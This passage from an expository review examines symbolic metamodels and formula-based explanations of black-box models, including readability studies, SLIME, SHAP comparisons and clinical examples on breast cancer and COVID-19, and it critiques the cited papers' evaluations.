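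Sometimes no formula on the front is both short and accurate enough. On Yao and colleagues' metal-surface task, reducing the formula from 1,912 coefficients to 801 raised the test error only from 0.23 to 0.27 electronvolts. That is a good trade-off, but a formula with 801 coefficients is still too long to read, and the two-term version described earlier lost most of the accuracy.

### Short formulas that nobody can read

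A formula can also be short, closed-form and still unreadable. Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, give a remarkable example. Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that describe how certain symmetries combine. Each depends on three partitions, or ways of writing a number $n$ as a sum, and mathematicians have looked for a combinatorial description of them since 1938. The researchers wanted to predict whether a coefficient is zero from a single number $b$, which they calculate from the three partitions. They trained a neural network with four hidden layers and ran PySR on its outputs. The result was

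$$F(b)=\left[\cos\left(\sqrt{\cos\left(\sin(\ln b^2)^2\right)}+\cos(\ln b)\right)\right]^3$$

They predict a nonzero coefficient when $F(b)\ge\frac12$, and this prediction is right about 83% of the time. The formula has only 16 nodes if each power counts as an operation with two inputs, but it is hard to see what anyone could learn from it.

The same paper shows that the cosines are unnecessary. Logistic regression on $b$ is also about 83% accurate. The best simple cutoff, near $b=80$, gives about 85%, which is roughly the most that $b$ alone allows. So the whole formula could be replaced by the rule "nonzero if $b$ is below 80", with no loss of accuracy. (Transformers that receive the full partitions reach over 99%.)

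The formula also has a defect that is easy to miss. It is undefined at $b=0$, which occurs for every $n$, and it predicts a zero coefficient for any $b$ between 0.2 and 6.5. But Butbaia and colleagues report that for $n=18$ and $n=20$, every coefficient with $b$ below about 43 is nonzero. Such small values of $b$ are probably too rare to affect the accuracy much. With the simple cutoff, a reader could easily see the prediction for small $b$.

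G-functions have a similar problem. The reviewer who asked for a Pareto front also doubted that "combinations of Bessel functions and alike will help most practitioners." After reading the reply from Alaa and van der Schaar, the reviewer raised the score by one point but still had some reservations about interpretability. The meta-review lists the justification for calling the models interpretable among the main shortcomings the reviewers discussed.

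*Learning outside the Black-Box* concedes that its formulas frequently involve unfamiliar functions and that some practitioners are unlikely to find them interpretable. But it argues that this need not prevent understanding, because one can differentiate the formulas and expand them into simple polynomials around any input. Around one particular wine, its two-term formula for the wine-quality network is approximately

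$$1.001-0.234z_1+0.328z_2$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are weighted sums of the 11 features. Alcohol, sulphates and pH have the largest weights in this expansion. LIME also ranked these three highest, but it considered two measures of sulphur dioxide important as well.

This reply is correct, but it removes much of the reason for having a formula. The reader now reads a local polynomial instead of the G-functions, and one can estimate the linear part of that polynomial by querying the black box at 12 nearby points. The formula does make it easy to compute such a polynomial anywhere, including second-order terms that would take many more queries to estimate. These properties are useful in a computer program, but they don't require the formula to be readable, and the polynomials describe the black box only if the formula's slopes match those of the black box.

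### What people can do with a formula

None of the complexity counts above came from studying readers. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) describes one of the few experiments on readers. The researchers showed 20 people 25 formulas for ten seconds each. The participants then wrote each formula down from memory and rated how easy it was to understand.

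People generally rated formulas with up to seven nodes as easy or very easy. Of the three formulas with ten nodes, between 6 and 11 people reproduced each correctly, and nobody reproduced the formulas with 16 and 17 nodes. Size alone explained 79% of the variation in the ratings, so counting nodes is not a bad start. But formulas of the same size could be very different:

| Formula | Nodes | Correct, out of 20 | Rating (0 = very easy, 1 = very difficult) |
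|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln x+\ln y-\ln t-\ln x$ | 11 | 12 | 0.375 |
| $tx/u-(y-z)/x$ | 11 | 2 | 0.625 |

The first formula consists of four similar blocks. In a linear model of the ratings, nesting made formulas harder to understand and having several compact blocks made them easier.

Writing a formula down from memory is a strange test of understanding, though, because a clinician would normally have the formula on paper. Only one person correctly reproduced $0.1t+0.5u+0.2z+0.4y+0.3x$, and the median rating was "difficult", but anyone reading it can see what each variable does.

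Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested what people can do with a formula they can see. Their online survey drew 334 responses, mostly from people reached through universities and social media. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were. Half the questions tested simulatability, the ability to work out a model's output. For example, one asked what $\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$ is closest to when $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$ (the answer is $-41$). The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, to test decomposability, the ability to understand a model by its parts.

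The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a linear formula to the result, as a percentage:

$$79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_{na}-4.5\,n_{nac}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{na}$ the number of operations other than the four arithmetic ones, and $n_{nac}$ the number of times a non-arithmetic operation directly contains another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while putting a sine directly inside another non-arithmetic operation lowers it by 8.6.

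This measure separates formulas that a node count treats as similar:

| Formula | Nodes | Predicted readability |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1t+0.5u+0.2z+0.4y+0.3x$ | 19 | 71% |
| $1/(1+e^{0.086b-7.28})$, the logistic regression for Kronecker coefficients | 10 | 71% |
| The nested cosine formula for Kronecker coefficients | 16 | 5% |

The 5% is an extrapolation, since the survey's formulas had at most four levels and this one has about ten. The measure is also rough in general, because it is based on 73 combined data points and explains only about half of the variation between them. Its coefficients come from the answers of people comfortable enough with formulas to take a maths quiz, so they may not apply to clinicians.

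Virgolin and colleagues then used the measure instead of formula size in a genetic search. On 13 data sets, at the same level of trade-off, the resulting formulas were as accurate as those found by minimising size, or significantly more accurate. The researchers also call them arguably more interpretable. A PySR user could try something similar by supplying the measure as a custom definition of complexity.

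But being able to work out a model's output doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran large experiments in which people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others didn't. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely than other participants did when it would have helped them. Seeing the coefficients even made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. This result is a concern for metamodels because one of the main reasons to write down a formula is to find the black box's mistakes. An auditor with time to differentiate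 the formula may do better than someone glancing at it while making a decision, but the experiments didn't test that.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as stand-ins for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. Another problem is that they can't show which formulas a person would understand. A language model with a calculator can evaluate the nested cosine formula as easily as a straight line, so both would score as perfectly simulatable.

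### Describing the shape instead of the equation

Mihaela van der Schaar, one of the two researchers who introduced symbolic metamodels, and Krzysztof Kacprzyk have since argued that equations are often the wrong target, because readers usually want to know how a function behaves. With the cardiovascular formula, they want to know that for older people the risk keeps rising with blood pressure, while for people with $x_1$ below 0.69 it peaks and then falls. Learning this from an equation means finding the equation and then analysing it, and the analysis can be difficult or impossible if the equation is complicated.

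"Shape Arithmetic Expressions" (2024) deals with relationships that no short equation describes, such as the full curve of a material's stretch under stress. It combines arithmetic with flexible one-variable curves, which the reader views as plots rather than as formulas. For example, a model might multiply a curve for age by a curve for blood pressure. Limiting an expression's size isn't enough to keep it transparent, so the paper also proposes rules for building transparent expressions.

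*No Equations Needed* (2025) goes further for systems that change over time. Its method predicts a description of the behaviour, such as a drug concentration that rises to a peak and then decays to zero, without first finding a differential equation. A user can edit this description if it is biologically implausible, whereas it is often unclear how to change an equation to get the desired behaviour.

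This argument is good for clinicians, who rarely do algebra with a risk model, but weaker for physicists, who need equations for further calculations. Shapes also become hard to describe when features interact, because the curve for blood pressure may then differ at every age. In the cardiovascular example, a single threshold separates the two shapes, but a black box with ten interacting features may have no such simple description. A description of the shape also needs the same checks against the black box as a formula does.

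### Shrinking the region

Instead of making the formula longer, one can ask it to cover fewer inputs. Take a young person with high blood pressure, at $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=0.9$. Near this point, the cardiovascular formula is approximately

$$0.047+0.37(x_1-0.2)-0.095(x_2-0.9)$$

This formula is easy to read, and it correctly shows that the predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises. But for an older person with the same blood pressure, at $x_1=0.8$, the true slope is $+0.15$, so a local formula is useful only if the reader knows where it stops applying.

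Linear formulas often work only in very small regions. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, allows any formula that a symbolic search can find, so the region can be larger. *SymTorch*'s version starts with the input to be explained, $x^*$, and finds the $J$ most similar real cases. It then generates random points around $x^*$, by default with half the variance of those cases, and looks for the formula $s$ that minimises

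$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{random}}e^{-\|x^*-z\|^2/\sigma^2}\left(f(z)-s(z)\right)^2+M\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{real}}\left(f(z)-s(z)\right)^2$$

The exponential gives random points more weight the closer they are to $x^*$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast that weight falls with distance. $M$ sets how much the real cases count, which helps keep the formula faithful where real inputs occur. A larger $J$ makes the region larger.

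*SymTorch* compares SLIME with LIME on eight data sets, six for classification and two for regression. For each data set, the researchers trained a neural network, chose five inputs at random and tested both methods on 500 new points near each one. They conclude that SLIME was better on every measure. For the two regression data sets, the averages over the five inputs are:

| Data | LIME, $R^2$ | SLIME, $R^2$ | LIME, squared error | SLIME, squared error |
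|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | $-36.4$ | 0.12 | 14.5 | 0.37 |
| Concrete strength | $-20.1$ | 0.22 | 1.7 | 0.07 |

SLIME is far ahead, but its scores are poor. At four of the ten inputs its $R^2$ is negative, meaning a constant would have matched the network better. For one group of Californian houses, SLIME returned the short formula $-0.36x_2+1.43x_0/x_5$, with an $R^2$ of $-0.17$.

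LIME's scores are so low that they are probably due more to the test than to the limits of linear formulas. A linear formula fitted by least squares to points from the test region would do at least about as well as a constant, so its $R^2$ could hardly be far below zero. But the researchers ran LIME with its default settings, which sample from the range of the whole training set, and then tested it in SLIME's much smaller region. Fitting a linear formula to SLIME's own points would give a fairer comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the symbolic formulas and how much from the choice of region.

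The claim that SLIME won on every measure is also not quite right. On the Adult data, which concern people's incomes, its average cross-entropy was worse than LIME's (3.72 against 0.69), mostly because of a single input with a cross-entropy of 15.9. SLIME did better on average on the other measures for these data, such as agreement with the network's decisions.

Nor are the local formulas always short. For one person in the Adult data, the predicted probability was

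$$\frac{1}{x_{24}+(x_{33}+x_{25})\left(x_{38}+32.9\left(x_{48}+x_{47}-1.03(x_{24}+x_{49})(x_{11}+x_{61})\right)\right)+1.06}$$

This formula uses nine of the 108 features. It isn't too bad by the survey-based measure, because it contains only arithmetic, but a person would learn little from it about why the model put them in a particular income group. Shrinking the region makes a short formula possible, but one still has to choose how short it should be.

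### What doctors and courts require

Part of the motivation for symbolic metamodels comes from the American Joint Committee on Cancer, which develops the widely used system for staging tumours. In 2016 the committee published criteria for endorsing models that predict an individual patient's outcome, and Alaa and van der Schaar cite these criteria as requiring transparent equations.

The committee's 13 requirements and three reasons for exclusion concentrate on how well a model predicts, whether others can implement it and whether it is clinically relevant. To meet the requirement on implementation, developers can publish enough detail for others to run the model or give free access to it. A published formula satisfies this, but a free online calculator that runs a black box might too. The criteria also require evidence about predictions for real patients, so anyone submitting a metamodel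 would have to validate it on patients like any other risk model, not just show that it matches another model.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that handing someone a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, doesn't satisfy their right under EU data-protection law to meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision. Neither does a detailed description of every step. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The Court said the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form that the person can understand. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

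The ruling concerns complex formulas, so it leaves open whether a very short one could be enough. But for most people, "with 200 euros more income a month you would have been accepted" is more useful than a short equation. A metamodel can help find such a statement, because a short formula is easy to solve for the income at which the decision changes. However, the law concerns the procedure the company applied, which was the black box. The company should therefore run the black box with the changed income and make the statement only if the decision changes.

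## Drawing explanations from the formula

A clinician who sees a patient's predicted risk may want to know whether blood pressure mattered more than age, and whether the effect of blood pressure depends on age. The clinician can answer both questions from the formula's derivatives, provided those derivatives match the black box's.

### Importance and interaction at one point

Near a chosen input, a smooth formula is approximately a quadratic, its second-order Taylor expansion. With two features, and with $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the distances from the chosen input $x_0$, this is

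$$g(x)\approx g(x_0)+g_{x_1}u_1+g_{x_2}u_2+\tfrac12g_{x_1x_1}u_1^2+\tfrac12g_{x_2x_2}u_2^2+g_{x_1x_2}u_1u_2$$

where the subscripts denote derivatives at $x_0$. The slopes $g_{x_1}$ and $g_{x_2}$ measure the importance of each feature, and the mixed derivative $g_{x_1x_2}$ measures their interaction.

Take the young person with high blood pressure again, at $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=0.9$, where the cardiovascular formula gives a risk of 0.047.

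| Derivative of $x_1x_2(1-x_2e^{-x_1})$ | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in age | $x_2-x_2^2(1-x_1)e^{-x_1}$ | 0.369 |
| Slope in blood pressure | $x_1(1-2x_2e^{-x_1})$ | $-0.095$ |
| Second derivative in age | $x_2^2(2-x_1)e^{-x_1}$ | 1.194 |
| Second derivative in blood pressure | $-2x_1e^{-x_1}$ | $-0.327$ |
| Mixed derivative | $1-2x_2(1-x_1)e^{-x_1}$ | $-0.179$ |

The expansion is therefore

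$$0.047+0.369u_1-0.095u_2+0.597u_1^2-0.164u_2^2-0.179u_1u_2$$

By this measure, age matters about four times as much as blood pressure for this person. For someone slightly older with slightly lower blood pressure, at $(0.3,\,0.8)$, the linear part gives 0.094, the whole expansion 0.100 and the formula 0.098.

The negative mixed derivative means that the slope in blood pressure becomes more negative with age, but only up to about $x_1=0.27$, where the mixed derivative changes sign. At $x_1=0.8$ the expansion gives a slope of $-0.20$ in blood pressure, although the true slope there is positive. It is therefore safer to examine the expression in the last row over the whole range of ages than to rely on its value for one patient. A global formula allows this, unlike a local linear explanation.

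Alaa and van der Schaar instead multiply out the expansion's interaction term and add parts of it to the importance of each feature, so the importance of age depends on where the blood-pressure scale starts. Their printed version also omits a constant, $x_{0,1}x_{0,2}\,g_{x_1x_2}$, and would give this patient a risk of 0.080 instead of 0.047. Their experiments rank features by the first-order terms, so the omission probably didn't affect the results.

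They add that a metamodel can quantify interactions among three or more features. This is true of formulas in general, but the form they use in practice can't express three-way interactions.

### Are LIME, SHAP and additive models special cases?

Alaa and van der Schaar describe LIME as a special case of the expansion and write that SHAP and generalized additive models compute the expansion's single-feature terms. A generalized additive model sums a separate function of each feature. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

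Two features can be revealed in only two orders. Suppose the features are independent and uniformly distributed, so that the average risk is 0.162. Revealing the young person's age first lowers the expected risk to 0.045, and revealing the blood pressure then raises it to 0.047. In the other order, revealing the blood pressure raises the expected risk to 0.236, and revealing the age then lowers it to 0.047. Age is therefore assigned the average of its two changes, $-0.117$ and $-0.189$, which is $-0.153$. Blood pressure is assigned the average of 0.002 and 0.074, which is 0.038.

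| Measure for the same patient | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the formula | 0.369 | $-0.095$ |
| Slope of the best linear fit over the whole square | 0.386 | 0.236 |
| Contribution in the best additive model | $-0.117$ | 0.074 |
| SHAP value | $-0.153$ | 0.038 |

The slopes and the SHAP values are both correct, although they have opposite signs for each feature. This person's youth lowers the risk compared with the average person's, but getting older would raise it. Their high blood pressure raises the risk compared with the average, but a further increase would lower it.

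In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) distinguish gradient methods, which use an infinitesimal region around the input, from methods like SHAP, which use the finite difference between the input and a reference.

The claim about LIME holds in the limit as the neighbourhood around the input shrinks, where the coefficients of LIME's linear model approach the slopes in the first row. With a very wide neighbourhood, they approach the second row, where blood pressure has a different sign. If the black box is made of decision trees, the small-neighbourhood limit is not useful, because the slopes are zero almost everywhere.

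The claim about SHAP and additive models holds if the formula is additive. The Taylor series then separates into one part per feature, and each part equals the feature's SHAP value except that it measures the change from $x_0$ instead of from the average. If the formula contains an interaction, the three methods treat the joint effect differently. In the example, the additive model misses the true risk by $-0.072$. SHAP gives half of this to each feature, which explains the difference between the last two rows. The Taylor expansion keeps the interaction as a separate term.

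A formula can supply SHAP values, even though SHAP is not a truncated Taylor expansion. Integrating the cardiovascular formula gave the values above without any queries to a black box.

### Ranking features on synthetic data

Both the 2019 method and SMPF, the 2023 method that builds trees from primitive functions, were tested on how well their slopes identify the features that matter. The tests used three data sets that Chen and colleagues designed to test their own method, L2X, which trains a neural network to choose the most informative features for each input. Each input in these data sets has ten features, mostly drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a rule turns some of them into a score that determines the probability of each class.

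| Data set | Score | Relevant features | Best median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | 4 | 2.5 |
| Switching | Depends on $X_1$: either $X_2^2+\dots+X_5^2-4$, or the additive rule applied to $X_6,\dots,X_9$ | 5 | 3 |

In the switching data, $X_1$ is near either 3 or $-3$, and its value determines which four other features are relevant. For each input, a method ranks all ten features by importance, and its score is the median rank of the relevant ones, with lower scores being better.

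Alaa and van der Schaar trained a neural network with 200 hidden units on each data set, fitted a metamodel to the network, and used the metamodel's slopes to rank the features for 1,000 inputs. They report that the metamodel was competitive with L2X on all three data sets and ranked features better than a formula from genetic search. They acknowledge that it didn't always beat LIME and SHAP.

*Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* repeated the test with SMPF. SMPF had the best median rank on XOR and was among the best methods on the additive data. On the switching data, it did about as well as Symbolic Pursuit, genetic search and the 2019 method, and only SHAP did better.

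SHAP probably does better because slopes don't show that $X_1$ acts as a switch. When $X_1$ is near 3, a small change in it doesn't affect which features count, so its slope is close to zero even though it controls the whole prediction. SHAP can reveal this control because it compares the input with typical ones, about half of which have $X_1$ near $-3$. The slopes of a perfect formula would have the same problem, but a reader could still see the switch in the formula itself.

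L2X also has trouble selecting control features, so it is a doubtful benchmark. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) tested it on three synthetic data sets with a control feature, and L2X selected that feature in only 24%, 31% and 62% of cases.

The additive data are also a strange test because $X_1$ practically decides the class alone for most inputs, yet a method loses points if it ranks $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ below features that have no effect. In the formula as printed, the first term exceeds 10 in absolute value for about 94% of inputs, while the other three terms together average about 3.

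The 2019 and 2023 comparisons omit two simple baselines that Chen and colleagues included: the size of the network's gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the input. A metamodel's slopes estimate the network's slopes, and with ten features, 11 queries are enough to estimate those directly. Without these baselines, it is unclear whether the formula helped.

In Chen and colleagues' own test, neither baseline was among the best methods on XOR, where SMPF later did so well. SMPF may have done well because it can delete a feature from its formula, which makes the slope for that feature exactly zero, while a trained network usually keeps a slight dependence on irrelevant features. If so, the formula scored well by departing from the network. The test's answer key lists the features that generated the labels, and these are the right answer for the network only if it learned to ignore the rest.

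### A linear black box

*Learning outside the Black-Box* tried to avoid such doubts by using a black box whose correct explanation seems obvious, $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_3$. The researchers drew each coefficient between 1 and 10, then scaled the vector $\beta$ to length 1. They used Symbolic Pursuit, LIME and SHAP to compute an importance vector at each of 30 random points, scaled these vectors the same way, and measured their mean squared distance from $\beta$. Over 100 repetitions, Symbolic Pursuit had an error of 0.02, while LIME and SHAP both had 0.66.

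For SHAP, this comparison is unfair. According to the documentation of SHAP, its value for feature $i$ of a linear model with independent features is

$$\beta_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's mean. This is a contribution to one prediction, not an estimate of $\beta_i$. It is zero for a feature at its mean and negative for one below its mean, if $\beta_i$ is positive.

Suppose $\beta=(2,3,6)/7$, the input is $(0.9,\,0.5,\,0.4)$, and every feature has mean 0.5. The exact SHAP values, scaled to length 1, are $(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$. The test would score these correct values as a very poor estimate of $\beta$, which is about $(0.29,\,0.43,\,0.86)$.

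Each $x_i$ is as likely to be above its mean as below it, so the scaled SHAP vector is zero on average. Its expected squared distance from $\beta$ is therefore $1+1=2$, or 0.67 per coordinate. The reported average error of 0.66 is almost exactly what perfect SHAP values would give.

LIME's identical error is also suspicious, because a linear model fitted to a linear black box should recover the slopes almost exactly. The standard LIME software sorts numerical features into ranges by default and scores the range that the input falls into, which could produce the same random signs. The paper doesn't give its LIME settings.

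Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, criticise other studies for using linear coefficients as the right answer when evaluating LIME and SHAP. They first convert every explanation into contributions to the prediction. For SHAP, they add back each feature's average contribution, and for LIME, they undo the standardisation of the features and multiply each coefficient by the feature's value.

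They then tested the methods on six additive models of house prices, reoffending and credit risk. Their error measure is 0 when an explanation has exactly the right proportions and 1 when it is unrelated to the right answer. SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. So LIME may still do somewhat poorly in a fairer test, but SHAP doesn't. On 2,000 synthetic models, however, all the methods they tested got worse as the number of features and interactions grew, though SHAP did best. A formula with explicit interaction terms could be most useful in those cases, but an experiment with a linear black box can't test that.

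### The wine example

*Learning outside the Black-Box* also derives an explanation from a formula for real data by expanding its two-term wine-quality formula around one wine. Crabbe and colleagues print all the coefficients in their supplement. The largest first-order coefficients are 0.31 for alcohol, 0.20 for sulphates, 0.19 for pH and $-0.12$ for volatile acidity.

LIME and the expansion differ most on free and total sulphur dioxide, which LIME ranks higher. Their coefficients in the expansion are only 0.07 and $-0.10$. LIME may rank them higher because it averages over a wider region, or the formula may have the wrong slopes. A few queries to the network would be enough to check the slopes.

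The second-order terms are $0.0623z_1^2-0.0002z_2^2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are again weighted sums of the features. Only the first matters. In $z_1$, volatile acidity has a weight of 1 and alcohol a weight of $-0.72$, so squaring produces an interaction term with the coefficient

$$2\times0.0623\times1\times(-0.72)=-0.090$$

According to the formula, alcohol raises the predicted quality less when volatile acidity is high. The same calculation gives volatile acidity an interaction of 0.086 with density, 0.077 with total sulphur dioxide and $-0.064$ with sulphates. The paper lists the interactions with alcohol, density and sulphates as important but leaves out total sulphur dioxide, which has a larger coefficient than sulphates. It also calls the feature fixed acidity, although the feature numbering suggests it is volatile acidity.

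These interactions are less reliable than the slopes. When one weighted sum dominates, its 11 weights determine all 55 pairwise interactions, so any two features with large weights in $z_1$ must interact strongly in the formula, even if they don't in the black box. For example, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ has no interaction, but a function of $x_1+x_2$ can match it with an $R^2$ of 0.96 if the features are independent and uniformly distributed. Where the sum is below 1, that function is $\frac23(x_1+x_2)^2$, which has a mixed derivative of $\frac43$, so a user would report a strong interaction that the original function doesn't have.

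Four queries are enough to check a suspected interaction. One changes each feature separately and then both together, and computes

$$f(x_1+h,\,x_2+k)-f(x_1+h,\,x_2)-f(x_1,\,x_2+k)+f(x_1,\,x_2)$$

For $x_1^2+x_2^2$ this is zero for every $h$ and $k$.

### Breast cancer

The main medical example in the 2019 paper uses data on 2,000 breast-cancer patients from the UK cancer registry. Alaa and van der Schaar trained an XGBoost model to predict death within five years from the five features listed earlier. They compared it with PREDICT, the risk equation most commonly used in practice, by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. In five-fold cross-validation, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.833 and PREDICT 0.762. XGBoost had an advantage because it was trained on other patients from the same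 sample.

They then fitted metamodels to both XGBoost and PREDICT and compared the feature rankings. They concluded that PREDICT overestimates the importance of some features and underestimates that of others, which may explain why XGBoost predicts better. They also used the formula to study how oestrogen-receptor status, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes interact.

The paper states that clinicians can use the accurate model through a transparent equation, but it doesn't give the equation, its $R^2$ against XGBoost, or its AUC. The gain of 0.071 over PREDICT is therefore a result for XGBoost, and it's unclear how much of that gain the formula keeps. The chart of feature ranks is also confusing, because its labels include HER2 status and whether screening detected the cancer, neither of which is among the five features.

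The ranks also come from the slopes of a smooth formula, and they can't be checked against slopes from XGBoost because a tree ensemble has no useful ones. One can still compare how the two models' predictions change over realistic steps, such as one more affected lymph node or a tumour five millimetres larger.

### COVID-19

*Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* reports how well its formulas predict. The researchers used records of 392 COVID-19 patients, with 20 features per patient, mostly blood tests. They counted an outcome as severe if the patient died, entered intensive care or needed a ventilator. They trained three tree ensembles, fitted a G-function metamodel to each, and tested them on 118 patients, 36 of whom had severe outcomes.

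| Black box | AUC of the black box | AUC of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.790 |
| LightGBM | 0.833 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Each formula's AUC was 0.04 to 0.07 lower than its black box's. With so few severe cases, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, so the size of the drop is uncertain. AUC measures accuracy here, and the paper gives no measure of fidelity.

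The formulas ranked total bilirubin and D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting) among the most important features, while the black boxes' own rankings, SHAP and LIME did not. The researchers present this as a discovery and note that medical studies support it. But they fitted the formulas to the black boxes' outputs, so if a black box makes little use of bilirubin, a formula that relies on it describes that black box poorly, even if bilirubin does matter in COVID-19.

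The ranking method may have caused the disagreement. The researchers ranked single features by the size of their linear coefficients. In the random forest's formula, the largest of these is 0.009, while the largest interaction coefficient is 3.81. A linear coefficient in this formula describes a feature's effect only where all 20 features are at the bottom of their scales, which is not true of any patient. Taking the slopes at each patient's actual values, as in the cardiovascular example, would have included the interactions.

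### More recent clinical work

Symbolic Pursuit is now easier to try on clinical models because AutoPrognosis, a software library for building prognostic models, includes it as an optional explanation tool. This doesn't show that any hospital uses it. Liu and Yang's 2026 audit of stroke models is closer to a practical application, but it used formulas to look for faults in the models, whereas the breast-cancer and COVID-19 studies used them to learn which features matter for patients.
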